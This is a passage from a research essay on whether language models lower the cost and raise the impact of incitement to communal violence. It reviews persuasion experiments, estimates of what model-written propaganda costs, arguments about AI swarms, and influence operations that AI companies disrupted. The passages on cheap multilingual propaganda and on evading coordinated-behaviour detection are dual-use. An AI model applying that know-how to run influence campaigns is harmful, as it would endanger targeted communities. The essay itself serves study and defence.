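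The models of late 2026 are much stronger in most respects and have probably narrowed these gaps. But a high exam score is limited evidence that a model can write a convincing post. A reader in Mekelle or Mandalay may notice a bookish phrase or a term that only outsiders use. Coded words are even harder to get right because their meanings can change within months, as happened with "junta" in Ethiopia. But a crude accusation with a name and a photograph hardly needs to be well written.

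Musser's formula can be used to estimate roughly how much a usable post would cost if fewer of a model's drafts were usable. If only 40% of GPT-6 Luna's drafts in Tigrinya were usable, instead of 75%, and wages and reviewing speed stayed the same, a usable post would cost about 15 cents, or 58% less than one by a human writer. Under the same assumptions about prices, wages and speed, the model would save money as long as more than about 17% of its drafts were usable.

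The calculation assumes that the operator has a reviewer who reads Tigrinya. A local group has plenty of such people, but they could also write the posts themselves. A foreign operator would have to either recruit and pay a reviewer, who might reveal the operation, or publish text that nobody on the team can read. With a language model, a foreign operator therefore still needs some fluent staff, though fewer, unless it is willing to accept embarrassing mistakes.

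Using a model also costs more in some scripts, because it may split a Burmese or Amharic word into many more tokens than an English one. Petrov and colleagues found in 2023 that the same text could take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. This hardly matters at current prices. If a short post of 40 tokens took 15 times as many, it would use 600 tokens, which cost three hundredths of a cent with GPT-6 Luna.

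The price difference is largest for translating longer texts. If a translator charges five cents a word, a 500-word article costs $25. GPT-6.2 Sol would translate it for about seven cents, even if that took 7,000 tokens. Someone fluent would still have to check names, idioms and tone, which might take half an hour. At Musser's midpoint wage, the check would bring the total to about $2.80, nearly all of it wages.

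## Whether machine-written and tailored messages change minds

Text that is cheap to produce helps an inciter only if it influences its readers. Experiments since 2021 show that language models can change people's opinions, in some settings more than skilled human persuaders can. Most of this research concerns ordinary political issues, and very little concerns hostility toward another community.

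### Machine-written articles

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, compared real propaganda with articles by GPT-3, a model now many generations old. They took six articles from covert campaigns probably linked to Iran or Russia, on subjects such as American drone strikes and medical shortages in Syria, and had GPT-3 write three articles on each subject. In December 2021, 8,221 American adults read articles on two of the subjects and rated their agreement with the main claims. Their answers on the four subjects they had not read about served as the comparison.

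Among respondents who read no article, 24.4% agreed with the main claim, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version. Two of GPT-3's 18 articles did not make the intended claim. Without those two, the gap between GPT-3 and the original was too small to distinguish from chance. When the researchers gave GPT-3 better instructions and counted only its best article on each subject, agreement rose to 52.7%, higher than for the original. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers used the respondents' answers to pick the best articles.

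An increase of about 20 percentage points is large, but respondents answered right after reading, and few could have had firm views on whether Saudi Arabia had agreed to help pay for a wall on the Mexican border. The effect may be smaller on a villager who has lived beside another community for 40 years and already has opinions about it.

Later studies have broadly found that models write about as persuasively as people. Wack and colleagues found no significant loss of persuasiveness when DC Weekly replaced copied articles with model-written ones. Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, tested 200 participants in Hebrew and found that their opinions changed by similar amounts whether they dealt with a model or a person. The sample is small, and the result may not hold for low-resource languages such as Tigrinya, which has far less digital text than Hebrew.

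### Conversations, claims and accuracy

A model can also answer a reader's objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults, across 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a model for nine minutes on average, and rated it again. The effects are therefore points on this scale, not percentages of people persuaded.

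A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions by about ten points, compared with about seven for a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in training computation. Two versions of GPT-4o of similar size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently in the final stages. Models told to argue with facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be persuasive. Extra training for persuasion raised a small open-weight model's effect from about six points to nine, which matched the older version of GPT-4o, so an actor doesn't need the largest models.

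These gains usually came with more false claims. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, 62% were accurate when it was told to use facts and 78% otherwise. But the false claims did not seem to cause the gains. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims and was no more persuasive.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then compared newer models with human persuaders across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The table gives the average change in agreement with UK policy positions, relative to people who chatted with a model about something neutral.

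| Persuader | Change in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The models' advantage seems to come from volume. The models wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect very well, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. Participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false.

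This advantage may matter less for incitement than for policy debates. The posts about Meareg Amare contained a few accusations and an address, and the kidnapping rumor in India contained essentially one claim. Neither relied on a long exchange full of evidence.

Models can also persuade people of things that are false. In the experiments reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans were asked to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. In the first experiment, a model that argued for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100, and one that argued against it lowered belief by 12.1 points. The difference in size between these effects was not statistically significant. About 7% of the people who heard the case for a theory moved by at least 40 points.

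However, after a second conversation rebutted the false claims, participants believed the theory less than they had at the start. The misleading conversations also had little effect on what participants wrote in mock social media posts, so an inciter who needs people to spread a story would gain less from such conversations than the change in belief suggests.

### From opinions to action

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured what people did after talking to a model. In two experiments, 14,779 British adults could sign a real petition, on a cause such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare, with their name and email address. A persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

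Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, how much the conversations changed opinions was almost unrelated to how many signatures they produced. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while most of the increase in signatures came from existing supporters. That increase resembles the signaling effect in the studies of hate media, where a message leads people who are already hostile to take action.

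Signing a petition takes a minute and is legal, whereas joining an attack can lead to prison or death. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that they measured only acts that involve little effort or risk. The petition experiments make it plausible that a model could prompt hostile people to do something easy, such as forward a rumor, but they are weak evidence that it could get anyone to join an attack.

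### Tailoring a message to a person or a community

Tailoring a message to a person means choosing its argument and tone based on facts such as the person's age, politics or stated worries. Tailoring it to a community means using the local language and referring to events, grievances and names that its members recognize. A model can do either quickly if someone supplies the information.

The best evidence on personal tailoring comes from the 2025 experiments on 707 issues. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods: giving models a participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, training models on conversations that included nine further facts about each participant, and using all this information to pick the reply most likely to persuade. On average, tailoring added 0.43 points, with a 95% range of 0.22 to 0.64, and no method added more than one point in any study.

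The average conversation in those experiments moved opinions by 9.4 points, so personal data made conversations about 5% more effective. If effects add up across people, a generic version that reached 5% more people would have changed opinions as much in total. Reaching the extra people could well be easier than collecting facts about everyone.

The gain may have been small because a conversation adapts anyway. A participant who objects to the cost of a policy gets an answer about cost, whatever information the model had beforehand. A fixed message can't adapt this way, so it might benefit more from tailoring. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), a study of AI avatars and environmental attitudes, cites research in which messages fitted to people's psychology did better than generic ones, but notes that effects on beliefs, intentions and behavior differ.

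These experiments also test little of what fitting a message to a community involves. All the participants were fluent in English and lived in the UK, and the generic messages were already in English and about British issues. In a tense Ethiopian town, a generic message might be in the wrong language or blame the wrong people. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) suggests that context can make replies to hate speech more persuasive. That setting is closer to incitement, but the replies have the opposite purpose.

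*Less human than human threat language and relative dehumanization* reports a survey experiment in India that randomly varied whether people answered in Hindi or English and whether they read about a threat. Information about a threat from China made respondents dehumanize Chinese people more, especially in Hindi. Information about an Islamist terror attack had no detectable effect on attitudes to Muslims. The researchers suspect that respondents had already heard so much about a Muslim threat that one more message made no difference.

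The Hindi result is consistent with what Kenyans told Benesch about messages in their mother tongue. It also suggests cheap translation could help an outsider more than personal data would.

### Experiments on hatred and dehumanization

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a model's text makes people more willing to attack a real community. An important reason is that university review boards normally require researchers to get participants' consent and limit the risk of harm. In an incitement experiment, many of the people at risk would be members of the target community who had not consented. Researchers can correct a false claim with each participant at the end of the study, but they can't reach everyone who has already heard it from a participant.

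*Recalibrating the Compass* (2025), a paper on research methods, notes that concerns about risks to participants and to wider society often limit experiments on hate speech. Goldstein and colleagues had one board review the risks to respondents and another review the risks to society, even for articles about sanctions and drones.

Similar caution applies to research on immigration. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that models moved opinions on immigration by 0.203 scale points, compared with 0.135 for a video of a person, but the person in the video argued for immigration. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), the chatbot also took the immigrants' side. A model might be just as persuasive when arguing against immigration, but neither study tested that.

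There is more research on hateful material made by people. *Exposure to hate in online and traditional media* (Madriaza, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 55 studies published up to 2021. In experiments, exposure worsened attitudes toward the targeted groups by about 0.41 standard deviations, a moderate effect, with a margin of error from almost zero to twice that size. Exposure also reduced trust between groups but did not increase support for political violence. In two non-experimental studies, people who saw more hate were also more violent offline, but this may be because violent people look for such material.

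Researchers can reduce the risks by inventing the target. In *Animalistic slurs increase harm by changing perceptions of social desirability*, Enock and Over (2023) had 208 British adults read voters' comments about two fictional political parties. The comments about one party compared its members to animals. Support for harming that party was 58.2 out of 100, against 47.3 for the other. "Harm" meant protests, petitions to dissolve the party, and limits on its funding and use of social media. Everyone read about both parties, so some participants may have guessed the study's purpose.

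The slurs made the party seem nastier but not less human, which supports the view that dehumanizing language mostly expresses and spreads dislike. Landry, Ghezae and colleagues (2025) disagree in *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization*. They combined existing studies with a total of 128,022 participants and found that people who dehumanized a group were more likely to support violence against it, even after accounting for dislike. In new surveys covering several conflicts, 59% of respondents who rated another group as less than human said they meant it literally.

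The two findings can both be true. Years of propaganda about a real enemy might change people's idea of who is human, even if seven sentences with animal slurs about an invented party do not.

Landry and colleagues tested cause and effect by trying to reduce dehumanization. They showed some of 753 Americans an article and video testimony about Russian soldiers who regretted the invasion of Ukraine. Support for war crimes against Russian soldiers fell by 0.59 points on a seven-point scale. Dehumanizing material might therefore raise support for atrocities, but the two effects need not be equal, particularly among people who have already heard plenty of dehumanizing material.

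People also seem to dehumanize another group more when they think it dehumanizes them. In *Ameliorating War's Shadows*, an experiment on people's memories of war, participants led to think the other group saw them as less than human scored an average of 5.56 on dehumanization of that group, compared with 3.30 for those led to think it saw them as fully human. An inciter could therefore cause harm by inventing insults from the other community. But it is unclear from this comparison how much of the gap came from the hostile message and how much from the friendly one.

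### From a survey to a tense town

The experiment most directly about mob attacks tested corrections of rumors in India and Pakistan. In *Misinformation and Support for Vigilantism*, Badrinathan, Chauchard and Siddiqui (2024) had 3,300 people in Uttar Pradesh and Pakistani Punjab listen to news reports of mob attacks, modeled on real cases in which an unproven rumor preceded the violence. Some participants also heard that journalists had found the rumor baseless. The correction reduced support for the violence by 8–10% in India and 17–19% in Pakistan, and prior distrust of the other group did not weaken the effect. In India, corrections failed for rumors of beef smuggling, the most politically charged subject.

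The result suggests that belief in a rumor sustains some people's support for violence. Badrinathan and colleagues say it is untested whether hearing a rumor creates that support. People who approve of an attack won't necessarily join one, but widespread approval can discourage a government from punishing the attackers.

The results of the large persuasion experiments may not apply directly to a tense town. Participants were paid for their attention, and the conversations in the study with debaters lasted a median of 14 minutes, while someone scrolling past a post might look at it for a few seconds. The issues were also mild. A British adult can change position on a transport policy without losing friends, but persuading most people to attack a neighbor would take far more.

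The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the 2026 study again after five to ten months, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. A slow campaign of hatred would therefore probably need to repeat its messages, which models make cheaper.

Whether a belief fades matters much less when a rumor warns of an attack tonight. After Jawar Mohammed's post in 2019, most of the violence took place within two days. A false claim can cause harm in that time even if everyone stops believing it within a week. Corrections can also work, but people have to see them before a crowd arrives.

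Fear could make people more responsive to messages than survey participants are. A parent who hears that armed men are coming may act on the message despite doubting it, because ignoring it would be more dangerous if it were true. This seems likely, but the persuasion experiments do not test it, because nobody in them faced a threat. *Radicalization Leading to Violence*, an experiment with 319 people, offers weak evidence that circumstances matter. Making participants feel socially alienated raised their average support for political violence from 2.21 to 2.47, a small change at the edge of statistical significance.

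Existing hostility could strengthen or weaken a message's effect. Hostility leaves less room to change opinions, as the Indian result on Muslims suggests. But in the petition experiments, people who already agreed were the easiest to move to action. A small group can carry out an attack, so an average across thousands of survey participants could miss the few whose behavior matters most.

The sender may matter more than the wording. In the experiments, the sender was a stranger or a chatbot. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) varied the country that participants believed a model came from. A foreign label reduced the kind of trust people place in another person, but did not significantly change how far opinions moved.

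That result concerns arguments, which people can judge for themselves. A report that a child has been kidnapped in the next village is different, because most listeners cannot check it and have to decide whether to trust the person who passed it on. A friend, a preacher or a local official would usually be more convincing than a new account that posts fluent messages. A model can write the report for any of them, but a covert network without local ties would still need local people to repeat it.

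## Getting messages seen and gathering a crowd

A hostile post has no effect until someone reads it. A mob attack also needs enough people to turn up in the same place at about the same time, each expecting the others to come. Both steps could stay difficult even if writing the posts took no effort. Skeptics of AI propaganda expect this, while other researchers think networks of AI agents will make distribution easy too. Evidence from the operations that AI companies have caught so far mostly supports the skeptics' view, although the companies see only part of what happens.

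### Attention, accounts and trust

People have limited time to read, so if posts become easier for everyone to produce, the average post gets less attention. A well-funded campaign can also keep reaching the same few people. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to the Internet Research Agency's Twitter campaign during the 2016 US election. The researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

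Operators also have to keep the platform from deleting their accounts, because a deleted account loses its followers and a new one starts with none. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* (2026) reports that X identified about 200,000 Chinese bot accounts, about 200 of which were posting against AI data centers.

Older detection methods look for accounts that post the same text at the same time, the kind of evidence that linked the Myanmar military's pages. A language model can reword every post, which removes that clue but leaves others. *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) planted machine-written messages among real ones and recovered the campaigns by combining weak signals across users, topics and time periods. A campaign whose operator was trying to hide it might be harder to detect than these test campaigns.

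Trust is the hardest of these to buy, particularly in closed groups on messaging apps. A WhatsApp group has no ranking system to exploit, and outsiders usually need an invitation or a link to get in. A message leaves the group only if a member forwards it, normally to people who know that member. A rumor that people want to pass on therefore spreads for free, as the kidnapping film in India did, but it is very hard to spread one that they don't.

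In many of the places most at risk of communal violence, much of the population is offline. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 36% of people in Africa used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide. Radio was the most widely used news source across 38 African countries surveyed in 2024–2025. This limits how many people fake accounts can reach directly. But the connected minority includes many journalists, officials and religious leaders, so a false story that convinces a few of them can spread to people who are offline through talk shows and conversation. Those people may be unable to tell where the story came from, and a correction posted online may never reach them.

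### The skeptics' argument from demand

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that demand limits the consumption of misinformation far more than supply does. A larger supply would increase consumption only if misinformation were scarce or if many people wanted more of it than they could find. They think neither is true, because false stories are already free and abundant, and most go unnoticed. The average internet user in the countries studied sees very little misinformation, while a small group of strong partisans and people who distrust institutions consumes most of it.

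As evidence, they note that conspiracy theories are about equally easy to find everywhere but more popular in more corrupt countries. They also doubt that better quality or personalization would change much, because most people would never see the improved material. Because people consume much less misleading content than reliable news, AI would have to raise the appeal of misleading content 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to tip the balance. They think the cost of reaching people remains the bottleneck.

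*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) reviewed the 2024 elections and found that the large effects many people had predicted did not happen, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more.

The argument also applies fairly well to incitement. Hate speech was already plentiful in Myanmar and Ethiopia, and people there who wanted to read that a neighboring community was dangerous could easily find such claims.

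Simon and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from rich democracies with competitive media, and that the effects could be worse elsewhere. If a small, committed minority consumes most of the misinformation, that is reassuring about elections, which depend on millions of votes, but much less so about riots, which a few hundred people can carry out.

Demand can also rise suddenly. In *The Psychology of Rumor* (1947), Gordon Allport and Leo Postman proposed that the strength of a rumor depends on the importance of the subject multiplied by the ambiguity of the evidence, so if either is zero, there is no rumor. After an unexplained killing involving two communities, both are high, and reliable news may be scarce for a few hours. A model could supply a false explanation within seconds, but people have always invented them quickly, so the time saved may matter little.

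### The argument that AI swarms make distribution cheaper

Schroeder and colleagues reply that the 2016 Russian campaign was limited partly because it relied on human labor. They describe a "malicious AI swarm" as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to reactions, need little human supervision, and can work across platforms. In the earlier budget formula, a swarm would cut the cost of "everything else" as well as the cost of writing.

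A human operator can run only a few convincing personas at once, while agents could run thousands. Giving each persona its own habits and slang would help them avoid detection. Agents could also map which communities exist online and who belongs to them, test many versions of a message, and keep whichever gets the best response. An agent could spend months chatting about football before mentioning politics, which would be far too expensive with paid staff.

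On this account, the main danger is false consensus. People judge what is normal partly by what those around them seem to think, so many posts that seem to come from independent people may persuade where a single post would fail. This would exploit the signaling effect found in the hate media studies.

Some of the steps in getting messages seen already work in tests. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025) simulated an influence campaign and found that agents with more information about their teammates shared one another's posts more and converged on similar messages. The simulation had only 50 agents, and it cannot show whether human users would believe the messages.

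The later work on Africa by Schroeder and colleagues is more cautious. They find no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale, and they distinguish four levels of automation. At the first level, people use a model to write and translate. At the second, people direct sets of fake personas. At the third, agents adjust their own messages and targets, and at the fourth, they also revise the campaign's intermediate goals. The researchers expect mixed human-AI operations before autonomous ones, because an effective campaign still depends on people with local knowledge, established accounts and credibility.

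Language models' weak performance in African languages could limit a swarm, but it also weakens the systems meant to detect one. It is therefore unclear whether the shortage of training data in Tigrinya or Hausa helps attackers or defenders more.

### What the caught operations achieved

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used its model, Claude. The company rated most of them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for content confined to one community on one platform, to Category Six. The table shows six of the operations.

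| Operation | Main means of distribution | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Political posts in Kenya | Fake accounts and local influencers | One |
| French advertising firm | About 70 fake news sites and over 250 commenting accounts | Two |
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | About 1,000 fake accounts and a fake news site | Two |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | Videos on several platforms | Three |
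| Campaign linked to the United Arab Emirates | About 300 fake influencer accounts and a front organization | Three |
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | FM radio, Telegram and local news outlets | Four |

Anthropic reports that most of the content it found drew little or no real engagement, and that the largest genuine audiences came through state media. The operation with the widest reach had a radio station. A French firm published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but Anthropic found no sign that they spread beyond the firm's own network.

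The Malaysian case is the closest to communal incitement. A Turkish technology company used census data and millions of voter records to target disputes over race, religion and royalty in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. Its own dashboard recorded millions of views and likes for one official, but the software was designed to generate fake views, and investigators found no evidence that real communities took up the material. The operators knew in detail where their audience lived, but this did not give them a way to reach it.

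In October 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two further campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. The Russian operators ran a fake research center in Latin America and used ChatGPT to forge "leaked" documents and write scripts for audio recordings. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that at least some of the resulting stories reached enough people for fact-checkers to examine them and officials to deny them.

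The Russians' most successful trick relied on real institutions. The operators said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. One such event did take place. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), a Polish news report about it then led a far-right member of the European Parliament to propose an entry ban on Bandera's supporters. The hoax exploited an existing grievance between Poles and Ukrainians. It needed a school, a reporter and a politician to spread it, but none of them had to know who was behind it.

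The Iranian operators placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets under the names of seven invented journalists. One of the outlets had almost two million Facebook followers. The operators also produced batches of social media comments, which drew few likes, views or replies. The same model helped with both, so the difference in reach probably came from the outlets' existing audiences. Better writing can help an operator reach those audiences. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the model made the articles sound authentic enough for real outlets to publish, which an Iranian operation would have found much harder a few years earlier.

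Other reports have similar results. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* gives the lowest reach rating to a Chinese campaign against OpenAI itself, and the company's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) found that a Chinese network opposing American data centers did not spread meaningfully beyond its own activity. A Russian-linked think tank that falsely claimed UNICEF as a partner rated slightly higher, at the low end of Category Three, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*.

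One case gives the swarm argument some support. People linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style, and hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realize they were talking to an impersonator. They already trusted the activist, so the impersonators didn't have to earn their trust. The known scale was small, though, with one fabricated headline going to just over 30 contacts.

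These findings probably understate what AI-assisted operations can do. The companies often see a campaign while its operators are still preparing it, and in several cases they banned the accounts before an audience could form. They lose sight of the material once it leaves their platforms, and they cannot monitor operators who run open-weight models themselves. A rating based on public posts also misses what circulates in private groups. Reach is an imperfect guide to influence as well. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question.

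None of these operations seems to have tried to start a riot. The Central African one came closest when its operator asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them, but Claude refused.

### Why people join a crowd

Suppose 100 men in a town would each join an attack if they expected at least 30 others to come. If each expects to be alone, they all stay home, however much they hate the target. Private messages that make each man angrier will not change this, because the men still learn nothing about each other.

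They lack common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Michael Chwe argues in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that public ceremonies and popular broadcasts create common knowledge because audience members know that others are watching too. RTLM may have had this effect in villages where most people could hear it.

If fake accounts convinced all 100 men that 50 others were coming, all 100 would arrive, find a crowd, and stay. If the accounts reached only 20 of the men, those 20 would find too few others and go home. The deception works only if it reaches a large share of the right people in one town, and the operations that were caught were worst at this.

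People differ in how many others must be rioting before they join. Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) describes a hypothetical crowd of 100 people in a square. The first will riot alone, the second will join if one person is rioting, the third if two are, and so on up to the last, who needs 99. Everyone ends up rioting. If someone who needs two others takes the second person's place, only the first person riots, although the two crowds are almost identical.

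A few people who are willing to go first can matter more than a campaign that makes everyone slightly angrier, so the average level of hostility is a poor guide to whether a riot will happen. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that AI agents at the edges of social networks, where mobilization often begins, could prompt people to act. This is plausible for online acts such as forwarding a rumor, but less so in the street, where people can see how many others have come.

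Messaging groups make it easy to create common knowledge. Members can see who else belongs and who has answered, and in a neighborhood group they often know one another. A neighbor's promise to turn up is more believable than one from an unfamiliar account.

Research on phones and violence gives mixed results. *Technology and Collective Action* (Jan Pierskalla and Florian Hollenbach, 2013) found more organized violence in parts of Africa with mobile phone coverage, and attributed it to easier coordination. *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?* (Jacob Shapiro and Nils Weidmann, 2015) found that new coverage in Iraq reduced insurgent violence, perhaps because civilians could inform on fighters more safely. Both studies mainly concern armed groups. Mobs may differ, but they too risk alerting the police and their intended victims when they coordinate widely.

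In August 2024, after a week of anti-immigrant riots in England, a list circulated online naming immigration lawyers' offices and advice centers as targets for the evening of 7 August. Police prepared for more than 100 gatherings, but few rioters came, and thousands of people turned out to oppose them. The list was very widely publicized, so a lack of reach cannot explain why so few rioters came. Potential rioters also knew that the police had seen the list, and courts had begun sending people to prison for the earlier violence.

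### What local organizers do

Paul Brass studied Hindu–Muslim riots over several decades in Aligarh, a city in northern India. *The Production of Hindu-Muslim Violence in Contemporary India* (2003) describes an "institutionalized riot system", an informal network whose members have different roles. Some keep small quarrels and grievances in public view during quiet periods. Others decide whether to turn an incident into a riot, often when an election is near, and know whom to call on to fight. Much of this rests on interviews in one city, and some riots surely involve less planning. But Brass's description resembles Straus's account of Rwanda, where most prisoners said someone had recruited them in person.

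Organizers also need the police to hold back. Steven Wilkinson's *Votes and Violence* (2004) argues that Indian state governments that depend on minority votes usually use the police, which they control, to stop riots. If he is right, a few politicians can determine whether an attack lasts an hour or several days.

Local ties can also stop a riot. Ashutosh Varshney's *Ethnic Conflict and Civic Life* (2002) found that eight Indian cities with about 18% of the country's urban population had about 46% of the deaths in Hindu–Muslim riots between 1950 and 1995. More peaceful cities had business groups, unions and parties with both Hindu and Muslim members, who checked rumors with one another and pressed the authorities to act. Cities with strong ties like these may also be less prone to riots for other reasons. Still, the supply of hostile messages does not easily explain such an uneven pattern,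 since rumors and hatred existed well beyond those eight cities.

### What a model could take over

A model could do much of the work of keeping grievances in public view. It can rewrite an old quarrel as fresh news every day, run several personas who argue about it, and answer doubters. It could also monitor public posts for rumors that are starting to spread. An organizer who already runs dozens of neighborhood groups could use it to supply all of them with messages.

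Recruiting from a distance has also become easier. Anthropic describes a Chinese operator who spoke no Arabic and used Claude to approach people in Syria in the local dialect, translate their replies as they came in, and offer them money for information on Uyghur fighters. Anthropic does not say that anyone accepted. The Russian operation in Latin America did recruit local people, who according to Antoniuk apparently did not know who they were working for. Both cases involved collecting information, which is far less dangerous than joining a mob. A stranger's money may not be enough to make someone attack their neighbors.

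People still have to do other tasks in person. They have to vouch for the rumor, start the attack, show strangers which houses belong to the other community, and persuade the police or a politician to allow the violence. They risk arrest or injury, and they may change their minds, quarrel over money or inform on one another.

Language models therefore tend to help most those who have the least means of distributing their messages. A party with its own militia and thousands of loyal group administrators hardly needs a model, while a foreign operator gains a great deal from one but has no crowd to call on. The actors to worry about may be those in between, who have a trusted channel but few staff. The radio station in the Central African Republic, for example, already had listeners, and a single operator could use a model to help fill its broadcasts every day.

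## Recorded cases of AI-generated material in communal conflict

AI-generated images and videos have appeared around several recent outbreaks of communal tension, most often in India. No one has shown that such material caused an attack on another community in any recorded case. In some cases no attack followed, and in others so many rumors and real grievances were circulating that no one could isolate the effect of the AI-generated material.

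### Anti-Muslim images in India

The largest collection comes from the Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *AI-Generated Imagery and the New Frontier of Islamophobia in India*, published in September 2025. The center, a research group in Washington, chose 297 public accounts on X, Instagram and Facebook that regularly posted hateful right-wing content in Hindi or English and had large followings. In their posts from May 2023 to May 2025, the researchers found 1,326 AI-generated images and videos that attacked Muslims, and checked each by hand. Most fell into four categories:

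- Conspiracy theories, such as the claim that Muslim men marry Hindu women as part of a religious war.
- Exclusion and dehumanization, including pictures of Muslims as snakes in skullcaps.
- Sexualized images of Muslim women.
- Stylized violence, which made attacks on Muslims look attractive or funny, sometimes in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli.

Few such posts appeared before June 2024. Their number peaked that September, when a conspiracy theory that Muslims were sabotaging railways was circulating, and again in March 2025, when Ghibli-style pictures were widely popular.

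The study's headline total is 27.3 million engagements, but 24.5 million of those are views, nearly all on X. Likes, comments and shares total about 2.7 million. Instagram posts averaged about 3,900 of these interactions, compared with 1,500 on X and 400 on Facebook. Sexualized images of Muslim women drew the most engagement of any category, 6.7 million, a figure that must include views.

Because the researchers picked accounts already known for hateful posts, the study can't show how common AI-generated hate is in India. Such material was probably a small part of even these accounts' output, since 1,326 posts in two years is fewer than five per account. The study does not trace any attack to an image. Users reported 187 of the posts to the platforms, which had removed one by the time the center published its findings.

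Ordinary hate speech remained common. Dawn (2026) reports that India Hate Lab, a project of the same center, recorded 1,318 hate speech events in India in 2025. Videos from 1,278 of them first appeared on social media. The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), India's ruling Hindu nationalist party, has said the project presents a biased picture of the country.

### The BJP's posts in Assam and West Bengal

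India's ruling party, the BJP, has published AI-generated material. Bellingcat's investigation *How India's Ruling Party is Using AI to Boost Hate Speech* (31 March 2026) examined 499 photo and video posts from the party's official accounts in two states bordering Bangladesh. The posts were from December 2025, about four months before state elections. Bellingcat judged that 194 of them met the United Nations' definition of hate speech, and 31 of those contained obvious AI-generated imagery. It also examined posts by the BJP's main rival in each state.

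| Accounts | Posts | With obvious AI imagery | AI posts judged hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| BJP, Assam | 202 | 28 | 24 |
| BJP, West Bengal | 297 | 14 | 7 |
| Indian National Congress, Assam | 194 | 41 | 0 |
| Trinamool Congress, West Bengal | 357 | 15 | 0 |

Most of the BJP's hateful posts (84%) showed no obvious sign of AI use. But 74% of its AI posts were hateful, compared with 36% of its other posts. In Assam, Congress used AI in a larger share of its posts than the BJP did, and Bellingcat found none of them hateful, so access to the tools can't explain the difference between the parties.

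These figures probably undercount AI use, because Bellingcat counted only imagery with visible flaws, such as unnaturally smooth textures or several people with the same face. Deciding what counts as hateful also takes judgment, but the gap between the parties is too wide to be due to a few disputed posts.

The largest group of hateful posts, 66 in all, portrayed Bangladeshi Muslims and Muslims of Bengali origin as foreigners or infiltrators. Members of this community have lived in Assam since the late 1800s. Eight of the 66 posts had obvious AI imagery. In February 2026, after the period Bellingcat studied, the BJP's Assam branch posted a video that depicted the state's chief minister shooting at a picture of two men in skullcaps. One of the men was a Congress leader who is Hindu. A BJP spokesman said the party had expelled the person responsible. Congress complained to the police, but its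 spokesman knew of no resulting action.

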